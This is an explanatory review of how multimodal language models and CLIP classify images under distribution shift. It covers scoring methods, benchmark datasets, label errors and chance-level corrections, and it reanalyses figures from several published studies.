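# Multimodal Large Language Models as Classifiers of Out-of-Distribution Images

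## How does a language model classify an image, and when is an image out of distribution for it?

Image classification means assigning an image to one of several categories, such as animal species, or tissue with and without a tumour. Programs traditionally learned to do this from thousands of images that people had labelled by hand. A multimodal large language model (MLLM), such as GPT-4o, Gemini or LLaVA, takes both images and text as input and answers in text. Anyone can use it to classify an image by asking what the image shows, without first training it on labelled examples.

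Models usually classify images less accurately when the images are unlike those they were trained on. Researchers call this difference between the training images and the new ones a distribution shift, and an image from outside the training distribution is "out of distribution". The makers of a conventional classifier can check whether an image is out of distribution, because they know which images they trained it on. Most developers of MLLMs keep their training data secret, so showing that an image is unfamiliar to the model takes some argument.

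### From image to label

A conventional classifier is a specialist, meaning a model trained on data from one field. Its network computes a list of numbers from the image, called features, and a final layer turns these into one score per class. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their sum. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until the correct class tends to get a high probability. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained such networks for *WILDS*, a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts. Their model for wildlife pictures can only output one of 182 species, whatever the image shows.

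A contrastive encoder gets its classes from text instead. OpenAI introduced the best-known one, CLIP, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for texts, and both produce vectors in the same space. It learned from 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within each batch, training pushed the vectors of true pairs together and those of all other pairings apart. Classification reuses this skill. The user writes a short text for every label, the text network encodes each one, and the label whose vector points most nearly in the direction of the image's vector wins. The measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

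$$p(c \mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(\cos(v,t_c)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp\left(\cos(v,t_j)/\tau\right)},\qquad \cos(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

Here *v* is the vector of image *x*, *t<sub>c</sub>* is the vector of the text for label *c*, and *C* is the number of labels. The temperature τ controls how sharply the softmax separates close scores. CLIP learned τ during training, starting from 0.07, with the multiplier 1/τ capped at 100. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives the trained model's score as 100 times the cosine similarity.

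Take a picture from a camera trap, a camera that fires when something moves in front of it, and suppose the candidate labels are "bobcat" and "coyote". The similarities come out at 0.27 and 0.25. Multiplied by 100 they become 27 and 25, and the probability of "bobcat" is

$$\frac{e^{27}}{e^{27}+e^{25}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}}\approx 0.88,$$

which leaves about 12% for "coyote". A gap of two hundredths has become a fairly confident answer. At the temperature with which CLIP's training began, where the multiplier is about 14, the same similarities would give 57% and 43%. The list matters as well. Add "raccoon" with a similarity of 0.26 and "bobcat" falls to 67%, though nothing about the picture has changed. Nor can the formula return "none of these": it would divide the full 100% among the three animals even for a photograph of an empty clearing. With camera traps that is a practical worry, since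 wind in the trees also sets them off. In the collection that Beery, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) describe in *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset*, about half the images contain no animal.

The wording of the label texts also affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous ("crane" is both a bird and a machine), and single words were rare among the texts CLIP learned from. OpenAI's researchers found that the template "A photo of a {label}." alone improved accuracy by 1.3% on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 everyday categories. For satellite images, they used variants of "a satellite photo of a {label}."

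An MLLM often begins with the same kind of image network. In many open models, a CLIP image encoder computes the features, as Qu and Xie (2025) explain in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. A small network called the projector then maps the features into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model takes these mapped features as input along with the text of the prompt. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), outputs one, and repeats the process with that token added to the input.

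A user might send the camera-trap picture with the text "Which animal is this? Choose one: bobcat, coyote. Add a confidence from 0 to 1 and a reason." A plausible reply would be "Bobcat. Confidence: 0.9. The animal has a short tail and tufted ears." *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used a prompt of this form, with a question, a list of choices and a fixed answer template. The model generates the 0.9 as text, like the rest of the reply, so it is not comparable to CLIP's 88%.

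A prompt can include a closed list of all the permitted labels. Without one, the model gives an open answer, which somebody then has to match to a label. A closed list can be too long for the prompt. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, could not fit ImageNet's 1,000 names into the prompts of most of the public models they tested. Even with a list, the model may give an answer that is not on it, such as "lynx".

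One can avoid free text altogether by computing how probable the model finds each label. If a label *y* consists of the tokens *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y<sub>L</sub>*, and *q* is the text of the prompt, then

$$P(y\mid x,q)=\prod_{k=1}^{L}P(y_k\mid x,q,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})$$

and the label with the highest value wins. In practice programs add logarithms rather than multiply probabilities, which gives the same ranking. A product shrinks with every factor, however, so long names are at a disadvantage, and many researchers divide the sum of logarithms by the number of tokens. Suppose the model gives "bobcat", as a single token, a probability of 0.50. It gives "mountain" 0.30, and "lion" after "mountain" 0.98. The product for "mountain lion" is 0.29 and "bobcat" wins. After division by length "mountain lion" scores the equivalent of 0.54 and wins instead, mostly because "lion" was so easy to guess once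 "mountain" stood there.

*When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026), a study of biomedical text classification, explains that a softmax over the summed logarithms is the model's own probability distribution over the candidate labels, while the length-normalised score is a heuristic with no such interpretation. The heuristic is still used, for example to classify brain recordings in *Recasting Visual Language Models as EEG Foundation Models for Clinical Neurodiagnostics* (2026). Both scores require a separate calculation for each label and access to the model's token probabilities.

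Everything so far is zero-shot classification, in which the model gets only the task and the label names. The user can also put labelled images, called in-context examples, into the prompt before the test image. In *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) supply several images with a line of text for each ("Image 1 is" followed by its class) and then ask for the class of the next image. A prompt with seven examples is called "7-shot". The examples do not change the model's weights, but each token probability now depends on them as well as on the image and the question, so *P*(*y* | *x*, *q*) becomes *P*(*y* | *x*, *q*, *E*), where *E* stands for the examples.

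### Kinds of shift

We can think of a dataset as a sample from a joint distribution *P*(*x*, *y*) of images and labels. Different parts of that distribution can change.

- **Covariate shift:** the images change but the right label for any given image does not. Formally, *P*(*x*) differs between training and test while *P*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. *Example:* a model that learned dogs from photographs meets pencil sketches of dogs.
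- **Label shift:** the classes become more or less frequent, while each class looks as it did before. *P*(*y*) changes and *P*(*x* | *y*) does not. *Example:* deer make up most of the pictures at one camera and hardly any at the next.
- **Spurious correlation shift:** a feature that accompanied a label during training, without being part of what the label means, stops doing so. *Example:* a model that has mostly met water birds over water gets one standing in a wood.

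*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also defines semantic shift, in which the test classes are entirely absent from training. This definition suits a specialist classifier with 182 outputs, but it is hard to apply to a model that can write any word in the language and whose training data probably included most of them.

These shifts seldom occur alone in real data. Koh and colleagues note that camera traps differ in lighting, camera angle, background and vegetation, which causes covariate shift, and in how often each animal appears, which causes label shift. They therefore describe data by domain, meaning one source of images such as a camera or a hospital, and treat training and test sets as mixtures of domains in different proportions. The problem is domain generalisation if the test domains never occur in training, and subpopulation shift if they occur but in other proportions.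 This distinction affects which score to use. Average accuracy is a sensible target for a model applied to new hospitals, but a model that must serve every region of the world should be judged by its accuracy in the worst region.

Test images can be out of distribution for an MLLM relative to either its pretraining data or the in-context examples. In the second case, the experimenter controls both the examples and the test images. *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies domain, label and spurious correlation shifts between in-context examples and test images.

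### When nobody outside knows the training data

The definitions above all depend on a training distribution, which for most MLLMs only the developer can inspect. Even a model with public weights may rely on private training data. LLaVA's weights are public, but its image encoder is OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are not. Lin and colleagues also argue that in a model trained on loosely captioned images of all kinds, concepts blend into one another, and there may be no sharp boundary between what is in distribution and what is out. Researchers have instead used four substitutes for the training distribution.

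The simplest approach is to reuse the domains of existing datasets. If a specialist model trained on photographs classifies sketches poorly, the MLLM is tested on the sketches too. Han and colleagues did this with 13 datasets. But images that are out of distribution for the specialist may not be for a model trained on much of the web. GPT-4V, LLaVA and CLIP all scored so well on two of the most popular collections, PACS and VLCS, that Han and colleagues suspected the models' pretraining data included these domains. Zhang, Li and colleagues raise the same possibility. High scores on such datasets are encouraging for a user with similar images, but they are weak evidence of how well the model classifies unfamiliar ones.

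To identify datasets with a strong distribution shift, Zhou and colleagues compared the accuracy of four MLLMs on eleven datasets with random guessing. They reasoned that a model should do barely better than chance when its pretraining data contained little that resembled the test data. By this criterion, they identified four medical datasets as strongly shifted. The inference is weak, because a hard task also produces low scores. For example, Koh and colleagues point out that a detector will miss more ears of wheat where the plants grow densely, and would still miss them if it had trained on those fields.

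Researchers can measure the effect of a distribution shift by holding the test images fixed and varying the training data. On satellite pictures, a specialist model trained on older images reached 32.3% accuracy in its worst region. When its training set also included some images from the test period, accuracy on the same kind of test image rose to 48.6%. The shift therefore accounts for about 16 percentage points, and the remaining errors have some other cause. Only Google could run the equivalent experiment on Gemini, because it requires control over the training data.

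Outsiders can still make a rough check by looking at how well specialist models do. Zhang, Li and colleagues list a best published accuracy of 94.8% for Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset with a chance level of 50%. The images clearly contain the answer, so an MLLM that scores near 50% is missing something that can be learned. For the chest X-rays in NIH-Chest, the best published figure in the same comparison is 29.4%, so the difficulty of the task could explain much of a score near chance.

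A model may also misclassify images because the labels are unclear, whatever it has learned about such images. Han and colleagues gave GPT-4V drawings of molecules to sort into "active" and "inactive", and it performed at chance. In one reply, it misread the labels as referring to physical motion and wrote that a chemical structure has no active or inactive state in that sense.

Another approach is to create images that cannot have been in the model's training data. Han and colleagues started with pictures from domains that GPT-4V handled well, and which were therefore probably familiar to it. They added random noise to some and restyled others with ControlNet, a tool that uses the structure of an existing picture to guide an image generator. LAION-C, a later benchmark, uses distortions designed to be absent even from web-scale training sets. Altering existing images is a better-controlled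 test than a comparison with chance, because the object and label stay the same and only the appearance changes. However, distortion also removes information, and heavy noise would make a picture harder for a person to classify too.

The remaining substitute is to use contrastive models as a filter. Han and colleagues assembled up to 180 images per dataset that CLIP had misclassified. OODBench automates this approach. Several contrastive models score how well an object's name fits an image. The images on which they all fail form the hard set, and those on which they disagree form the easier one. People then check the result. This process produced about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. However, a contrastive model can fail because an object is tiny or half hidden, and such objects are not rare in photographs.

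Lin and colleagues in effect accept this and redefine the term. They call an instance out of distribution if the object is marginal to the scene or has an unusual form, because training puts little emphasis on such objects. They support the definition with statistical tests, including one that finds negligible overlap in meaning between their data and the training corpora of open models. This usage is defensible, but it does not imply that the model never learned from similar images. Filtering the data with CLIP also biases any comparison with CLIP, which scores zero on its own failures by construction. An MLLM built on a CLIP encoder may inherit some of those failures.

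Where the training data are open, none of this is necessary. Qu and Xie worked with LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, and measured how much more often two words occur together in its captions than chance would predict:

$$\mathrm{pmi}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

They then generated pictures of common objects in more and less usual pairings. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was 14 percentage points less accurate on the 5% of images with the most unusual pairings than on the 5% with the most usual. Captions are only a proxy for what the images show, but the result suggests that familiarity is a matter of degree, and that an ordinary object can be somewhat out of distribution because of what is next to it.

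### The datasets that recur

Most of the published tests use the same few datasets. The class and domain counts below come from Han and colleagues for the first five datasets, Koh and colleagues for FMoW and Camelyon17, and Zhou and colleagues for HAM10000 and NIH-Chest.

| Dataset | Imagery | Classes | What defines a domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Animals, people and objects in four media | 7 | Medium: photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch |
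| VLCS | Photographs of common objects | 5 | Source collection (4) |
| Office-Home | Everyday items | 65 | Type of picture: art, clip art, product, real world |
| DomainNet | Objects and creatures | 345 | Artistic style (6) |
| Terra Incognita | Camera-trap pictures | 10 | Camera location (4) |
| iWildCam | Camera-trap pictures | 182, 206 or 276 | Camera location (323, 414 or 552) |
| FMoW | Satellite images of buildings and land use | 62 | Year (16) and world region (5) |
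| Camelyon17 | Microscope patches of lymph-node tissue | 2 | Hospital (5) |
| HAM10000 | Close-up images of skin lesions | 7 | Subset of the images (4) |
| NIH-Chest | Chest X-rays | 15 | Subset of the images (2) |

iWildCam needs a word of explanation because its numbers depend on the edition. The version in WILDS has 182 species from 323 cameras. *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset* (2020) lists 276 species at 552 locations, and the 2021 edition has 206 species at 414 locations, of which 323 are for training. Han and colleagues cite the 2021 edition but give it 206 domains and 323 classes, which is the wrong way round. The slip does not affect their accuracies. It does change the chance level, from 0.3% to 0.5%.

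Zhang, Li and colleagues describe iWildCam as having 206 categories, but their table lists random guessing at 9.1%, which corresponds to 11 categories. For NIH-Chest they list 5%, which corresponds to 20 classes rather than 15. Two papers that each report a model "near chance" on a dataset of the same name may therefore have used different tests.

The MLLM studies also use small samples of these collections. Han and colleagues could send GPT-4V only 100 requests a day at first, and later 500, so they tested 180 images per dataset and then 1,800. Zhou and colleagues used 450. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin from sampling error alone is about ±7 percentage points with 180 images, ±5 with 450 and ±2 with 1,800.

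## How are the answers scored, and how much does the scoring change the result?

The scoring method can change an MLLM's measured accuracy by almost 20 percentage points, compared with a sampling error of about 2 points either way for 1,800 test images. An MLLM replies in text, so researchers have to decide which wordings count as correct, and what to do when the model names something that is not on the list of classes or gives no reply. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, attribute conflicting results in the literature to such decisions. Some studies find MLLMs much worse at classification than conventional vision models, while others find them about as good as contrastive encoders.

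### Two studies of many datasets

Two groups have each run one test procedure over a wide range of datasets. Han and colleagues compared GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision, LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters, and a CLIP ViT-B/16 model. Seven of their 13 datasets contain natural images, four contain medical images, and two contain drawings of molecules. The models classified two random samples, of about 180 and 1,800 images for most datasets, and a set of images that CLIP had misclassified.

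The other study exists in two versions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Eleven datasets contain natural or synthetic images, including rotated handwritten digits and computer-generated car interiors, and nine contain medical images or molecules. For the 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues added Claude 3 as a fifteenth model and reran the tests with newer versions of Gemini and Qwen-VL and with a model they call GPT-4. The scores of LLaVA, CLIP and most other models are identical in both versions, so the 2025 version compares new commercial models with older measurements of open ones. Its text also repeats some of the 2024 figures. GPT-4's score on DomainNet, for example, is 74.8% in the text but 78.4% in the new table.

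In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used the same versions of GPT-4V, Gemini and LLaVA as Han and colleagues, and adapted the same prompt, which asks for an answer, a confidence score and a reason. They used a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, so the CLIP scores of the two studies are not interchangeable. If any of the other three models scores very differently in the two studies on the same dataset, the cause is probably the choice of images, the label list or the scoring.

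In a prompt of this form, only the answer line counts, and it sometimes contradicts the reason given. Zhang and colleagues report a case in which LLaVA described a photograph of a house, stated that the house was the main subject, and answered "dog". Qwen-VL correctly described an empty camera-trap picture as a trail with rocks and brush, but answered "cat" with a confidence of 0. Both replies count as errors, although a person reading the reasons would conclude that each model had identified what was in the picture.

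### Closed lists, open answers and multiple choice

Kisel and colleagues used ImageNet to measure the effect of scoring, keeping the models and images the same while changing the scoring. ImageNet consists mostly of ordinary photographs, and researchers have long used it to train vision models as well as to test them, so it is not a benchmark for distribution shift. The experiment covered five MLLMs and 31,250 images from 625 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Four models could take all 1,000 class names in one prompt. The fifth, Google's PaliGemma 2, could only give open answers and scored 37.1%.

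In the closed-list test, the model had to pick one of the 1,000 names. A reply that matched none of them, ignoring capitalization, counted as wrong. This is strict because a sensible reply may not be on the list. For example, Qwen3-VL labelled one picture of a suspension bridge "Brooklyn bridge".

Kisel and colleagues therefore scored the same replies a second time. They used a text encoder to convert each reply from outside the list, and all 1,000 class names, into vectors, then took the class nearest to the reply as the model's answer. CLIP works similarly, but compares an image, rather than a text reply, with the class names. In the open-answer test, they prompted the model for the most specific name of the main object and again used the text encoder to find the nearest class.

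| Model | Replies outside the list | Closed list, outside replies wrong | Closed list, outside replies mapped | Open answer, mapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL (235B) | 10.5% | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| InternVL3.5 (38B) | 0.9% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (72B) | 26.8% | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |

LLaVA-OneVision thus scored 43.4%, 52.7% or 62.0% on the same images. It was 21 points behind InternVL3.5 under the strict rule but 3 points ahead with open answers. GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 did better with the list, and the other two models did better without it. The list of 1,000 names makes the prompt long, and LLaVA-OneVision may handle long inputs poorly. Its accuracy also fell when a request contained several images instead of one.

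For images with a valid label, the mapping recovered about 40% of LLaVA-OneVision's stray replies (3,148 of 7,792). Roughly a third of the stray replies from LLaVA-OneVision and GPT-4o consisted only of words from a real class name, such as a name with part of it missing. Another 6% of GPT-4o's stray replies were abstentions such as "I don't know". Strict scoring does not distinguish shortened names or abstentions from real mistakes.

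Replies that were not on the list were also more common when no listed label fitted the image. GPT-4o gave such replies for 4.0% of the images with exactly one valid label and 16.4% of those with none. CLIP cannot answer "none of these", so its answers give no such sign that the labels don't fit.

Smaller details of the procedure also changed the scores. Qwen3-VL's open answers scored 57.7% with Sentence-BERT, an older text encoder, and 68.7% with a newer encoder and each class name placed in several template sentences. Kisel and colleagues used whichever encoder gave each model its best open-answer score on these images, which slightly inflates the mapped results. In a smaller test with one image per class, asking for the class's number instead of its name lowered LLaVA-OneVision's score from 42.6% to 7.7% and GPT-4o's from 74.2% to 70.2%. Chance variation in the replies was negligible by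 comparison. Over 31 repetitions of the closed-list test, GPT-4o's average had a 95% margin of ±0.2 points.

The largest differences came from multiple choice, where the model is given the correct label and three wrong ones. When the wrong labels were random, GPT-4o scored 99.6% on the 625 images, compared with 74.7% when it chose from all 1,000 labels. LLaVA-OneVision scored 99.3%, compared with 42.6%.

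Kisel and colleagues then made the wrong options harder by using the classes that EVA-02, a specialist trained on ImageNet, most often confused with the correct one. They summarise the drop as 10 to 15 points, but individual models varied more widely: GPT-4o lost 9 points, Qwen3-VL 14, InternVL3.5 16 and LLaVA-OneVision 19. Options chosen for their similar names were less difficult. The nearest names to "lens cap" include "swimming cap" and "shower cap", which look nothing like a lens cap. This may partly explain why Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), who chose options by name, found a drop of only 2.3 points for Qwen2-VL.

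These percentages do not transfer directly to out-of-distribution images. Kisel and colleagues saw no stray replies with four options, so such replies should be rare with the two labels of Camelyon17 and more frequent with the 345 of DomainNet. The multiple-choice result applies more widely, because any short label list is in effect a multiple-choice test. The seven labels of PACS include "dog", "guitar" and "house", which are about as easy to tell apart as random options. A model can score close to 100% on such a list and still be unable to pick the right name from hundreds. HAM10000 also has seven labels, but they are all kinds of skin lesion, so the wrong options are hard to rule out.

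### Errors in the labels

Even a fair scoring rule gives misleading results if the labels are wrong. Trained annotators relabeled the 31,250 images for Kisel and colleagues, giving each image every ImageNet class they could see in it. About 58% of the images got one label, 38% got several and 4% got none. For nearly 10% of the images, the annotators found at least one valid class but rejected the original label. An answer counts as correct if it matches any of the image's new labels, and every answer counts as correct if the image has none.

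Under the new labels, GPT-4o rose from 76.4% to 82.4% while EVA-02 stayed at 90%, so the gap between them shrank from about 14 points to 8. The free points for images without a label do not explain the smaller gap, because it is still 8 points when we leave those images out. The other MLLMs gained between 8 and 11 points, and the contrastive encoders SigLIP and SigLIP 2 gained 3 to 4.

EVA-02 trained on images with the same kinds of labelling error, and it seems to have learned some of the errors. On the 1,894 images where the annotators replaced the original label with a single different one, it scored 26.8%, against 38.3% for GPT-4o. Specialist models probably have a similar advantage on shift benchmarks, because they usually train on other domains of the same collection and pick up its labelling conventions, which an MLLM has to infer from the label names.

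The new labels also have flaws. The annotators saw the 20 classes that a model ranked as most likely, which may have influenced them. Kisel and colleagues later had annotators recheck the images whose original label had been rejected, and showed them GPT-4o's answer among other anonymous suggestions. In about half of these cases, the annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer or added it to the existing labels. The true gap could therefore be even smaller, though seeing the suggestion may have made the annotators more willing to accept it.

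The 625 classes leave out most wild animals, because people without training cannot label them reliably. However, an expert had relabelled 159 images from four classes in the weasel family, and agreed with the original label on only 70% of them. On these images, GPT-4o was 9 points behind EVA-02 when scored against the original labels, but 4 points ahead (84.3% to 80.5%) when scored against the expert's. With so few images the lead could be chance, but label errors accounted for much of the deficit.

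Multiple choice hides errors of this kind. When the option marked correct was a label that the annotators had rejected, and the other three options were random, GPT-4o chose the rejected label almost every time. None of the other options was better, and the test counted these answers as correct.

### Testing on the images that CLIP got wrong

Han and colleagues conclude from the results on CLIP's failures that GPT-4V is robust on challenging samples. On Camelyon17, GPT-4V answered 157 of the 180 queries about CLIP's failures and got all 157 right, while LLaVA got 5 of the 180 right. But on 1,800 random images from the same dataset, GPT-4V scored 51.3%, LLaVA 50.8% and CLIP 49.7%, all close to the chance level of 50%.

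This can happen because there are only two classes. If CLIP answered "normal" for each of 100 tissue patches, 50 with a tumour and 50 without, it would get only the tumour patches wrong, so the collection of its failures would contain only tumours. A second model that always answered "tumour" would score 100% on this collection and 50% on random patches, although it could not tell a tumour from healthy tissue any better than CLIP.

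The published figures allow a more precise check. Let *c* be CLIP's accuracy on random images, *a* the other model's accuracy on random images, and *f* its accuracy on CLIP's failures. Its accuracy *r* on the images that CLIP got right then follows from

$$a=(1-c)\,f+c\,r \quad\Rightarrow\quad r=\frac{a-(1-c)\,f}{c}$$

For GPT-4V this gives

$$r=\frac{0.513-0.503\times 1}{0.497}\approx 0.02$$

GPT-4V was therefore right on all the images that CLIP got wrong and on about 2% of those that CLIP got right. With two classes, this means the models gave opposite answers on about 99% of all images. The same calculation for LLaVA gives an *r* of 99%, so LLaVA agreed with CLIP on almost all images.

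We would expect this pattern if GPT-4V nearly always gives one answer while CLIP and LLaVA nearly always give the other. The arithmetic does not prove this, because two models could also divide the images in the same way and attach opposite labels. But a constant answer is a much simpler explanation, and constant answers appear to be common. Several models in the study by Zhang and colleagues score exactly 50.0% on two-class datasets, which is what a constant answer gets when the classes are balanced.

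Both molecule datasets show the same effect. On the molecules CLIP got wrong, all of GPT-4V's answers were correct (179 in one dataset and 180 in the other), but on random molecules it scored 48.8% and 51.4%. These perfect scores are not evidence that GPT-4V can do the task.

With many classes, the problem is less severe, because a model that disagrees with CLIP can still be wrong. On DomainNet, GPT-4V scored 52% on CLIP's failures, and the formula implies about 79% on the images that CLIP got right. Images that are hard for one model therefore tend to be hard for the other, but GPT-4V also fails on about a fifth of the images that CLIP classifies correctly. A test set of only CLIP's failures leaves out those errors. A fair comparison would also need to test CLIP on the images that GPT-4V got wrong, or else use random images.

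### Queries without an answer

CLIP and LLaVA answered every query, but GPT-4V and Gemini did not. Han and colleagues calculated accuracy over the answered queries only. On the chest X-rays of NIH-Chest, GPT-4V answered 535 of 1,800 queries and got 45 right. They report this as 8.4% accuracy, but it would be 2.5% if unanswered queries counted as wrong. The chance level for the 15 classes they list is 6.7%, so GPT-4V is slightly above chance by the first calculation and well below it by the second.

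Suppose a researcher sends *N* queries, the model answers *n* of them, and *k* answers are correct. If the model had been made to answer everything, its accuracy would lie somewhere between these limits:

$$\frac{k}{N}\;\le\;\text{accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{k+(N-n)}{N}$$

For GPT-4V on NIH-Chest, the limits are 2.5% and 72.8%. The reported 8.4% is a good estimate only if the answered images were no easier or harder than the rest. Han and colleagues name usage limits, faults in the service and network problems as possible causes of the missing replies, and these should affect all images about equally. They also suggest that a model may fail to respond because an image is too unfamiliar. If so, leaving out the missing replies removes some of the images that a test of distribution shift is meant to include.

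Missing replies can change a ranking even when most queries succeed. The published scores on Office-Home are 92.2% for Gemini and 88.9% for GPT-4V, but Gemini answered 1,658 of the 1,800 queries and GPT-4V answered all of them. If missing answers count as wrong, Gemini drops to 84.9%, below GPT-4V. This adjusted comparison is more relevant to someone who needs a label for every picture, unless they can repeat failed queries, in which case the published scores are a better guide.

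Han and colleagues report an accuracy of 88.8% for GPT-4V on VLCS, but their published counts, 1,455 correct answers out of 1,799, give 80.9%. GPT-4V's accuracy of 79.7% on the smaller sample suggests that the count is right and the percentage is a misprint. If so, GPT-4V ties with CLIP on this dataset instead of leading by 8 points, and the five-dataset average that includes the misprint should be 76.1%, not 77.7%.

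### Label lists and chance levels

An accuracy of 12% is close to chance when there are nine possible answers (11%) but well above it when there are 62 (1.6%). Several of the chance levels that Zhang and colleagues list in 2025 do not match the stated number of classes. The appendix of the 2024 version includes label lists for many of the example cases, which resolve some of the discrepancies.

The prompt for NIH-Chest listed 21 labels, but "Fibrosis" appeared twice, leaving 20 different labels, which explains the chance level of 5%. The prompt for the camera-trap pictures of Terra Incognita listed ten labels, including "empty", so the chance level should be 10%. The table gives 14.3%, which would fit seven labels.

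The chance level of 11.6% stated for the satellite images of FMoW is probably a mistake. The appendix has no label list for this dataset, but no whole number of equally likely labels gives 11.6%, since eight would give 12.5% and nine would give 11.1%. The dataset description mentions 63 categories, which would give 1.6%. The models were probably given the full list, because their scores are close to those in the study by Han and colleagues, who count 62 classes. LLaVA has 14.8% in the 2024 version and 14.7% in that study, and Gemini has 26.8% and 27.1%. A much shorter list should have raised the scores in the 2024 version. Claude 3 also scores 11.6% in the same table, which puts it exactly at the stated chance level but at about seven times a chance level of 1.6%.

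iWildCam, whose chance level of 9.1% implies 11 labels rather than 206, looks different. Zhang and colleagues take the high scores there as a sign that GPT-4 and Gemini handle complex prompts well. But the two broad studies disagree sharply about the same versions of the same models. GPT-4V has 26.5% in the larger sample of Han and colleagues and 52.3% in the 2024 version of the other study. Gemini has 34.3% and 68.2%. A short list would explain why both scores doubled. The only list for iWildCam in the appendix belongs to a separate experiment with two species, so this remains an inference, but the higher scores are weak evidence that a model can choose among 206 species.

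Labels can also overlap. The label list for NICO++, a dataset of common objects in varied surroundings, contains both "flower" and "sunflower". GPT-4V answered "flower" for a basket of sunflowers, and Zhang and colleagues marked it wrong. In NIH-Chest, one X-ray can show several diseases, but the prompt asks for a single answer. A test that accepts only one label for such images will underestimate the model. Kisel and colleagues accepted any valid label.

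### Accuracy and macro F1

Both broad studies report accuracy, the share of correct answers. Accuracy cannot distinguish a model that guesses at random from one that always gives the same answer, since both score 50% on two balanced classes. Macro F1 can. For each class *c*, precision *P<sub>c</sub>* is the share of correct answers among all the times the model named that class. Recall *R<sub>c</sub>* is the share of the class's images that the model found. The F1 score combines the two, and macro F1 is its average over all *C* classes:

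$$F_{1,c}=\frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c},\qquad \text{macro }F_1=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}F_{1,c}$$

The imaginary model that calls every tissue patch a tumour has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for "tumour", so its F1 for that class is 0.67. Its F1 for "normal" is 0 because it never predicts that class. Its macro F1, the average of the two, is 0.33, whereas random guessing would score about 0.5.

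Accuracy and macro F1 differ more when some classes are rare. If 90 of 100 camera-trap pictures are empty, a model that always answers "empty" is useless to a biologist looking for animals, yet it has an accuracy of 90% and a macro F1 of 0.47. Accuracy can still be the better measure for someone who wants to know how many pictures will need correcting. Macro F1 gives a class with a handful of test images as much weight as one with hundreds, so a few lucky answers can shift the average noticeably.

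When classes differ in size, one divided by the number of labels is also a poor baseline for accuracy. XCOVFour, a collection of chest X-rays in the study by Zhang and colleagues, has four classes and a stated chance level of 25%. But 1,619 of its 4,431 images show healthy lungs, so a program that always answered "healthy" would be right for 36.5% of the collection. Qwen-VL scored 36.7% in 2024, about what that program would score if the test images had the same class proportions as the collection.

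## How well do MLLMs recognise common objects in unusual styles and conditions?

MLLMs recognise everyday objects in drawings, paintings and clip art with high accuracy, often higher than that of specialist models trained on the same collections. But large contrastive encoders are about as accurate or better, and all these models were probably trained on many similar pictures. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro named the object in only about half of the images with distortions designed to be new to them, but people who took the same test did about as well.

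### Photographs, drawings and clip art

The two broad studies share four collections of everyday objects, and Zhang and colleagues also used NICO++. The table gives accuracy in percent, using the 2025 figures for Zhang and colleagues and the corrected VLCS score for GPT-4V.

| Model | Study | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | DomainNet | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Han and colleagues | 96.1 | 80.8 | 77.8 | 58.2 | – |
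| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | Han and colleagues | 98.2 | 85.2 | 70.3 | 37.0 | – |
| GPT-4V | Han and colleagues | 96.9 | 80.9 | 88.9 | 68.0 | – |
| Gemini Pro Vision | Han and colleagues | 99.3 | 83.8 | 92.2 | 75.4 | – |
| Best listed specialist | Han and colleagues | 89.8 | 79.6 | 74.7 | 50.8 | – |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Zhang and colleagues | 97.7 | 73.4 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 88.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | Zhang and colleagues | 98.0 | 97.5 | 73.6 | 48.0 | 84.9 |
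| Qwen2-VL | Zhang and colleagues | 98.1 | 94.9 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 90.6 |
| Claude 3 | Zhang and colleagues | 97.9 | 83.1 | 79.5 | 74.1 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4 | Zhang and colleagues | 98.0 | 53.1 | 87.0 | 78.4 | 89.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Zhang and colleagues | 99.3 | 84.9 | 92.3 | 81.0 | 93.4 |
| Best published result | Zhang and colleagues | 99.0 | 85.5 | 90.6 | 65.5 | 88.5 |

PACS is too easy to be useful for ranking these models, since all the MLLMs and both CLIP models score at least 96%. The VLCS results conflict. LLaVA scores 85.2% in one study and 97.5% in the other, although both studies used the same version, and GPT-4 scores far below the older GPT-4V. This may be because a photograph of a street or a room can contain more than one of the five kinds of object, while only one label counts as correct.

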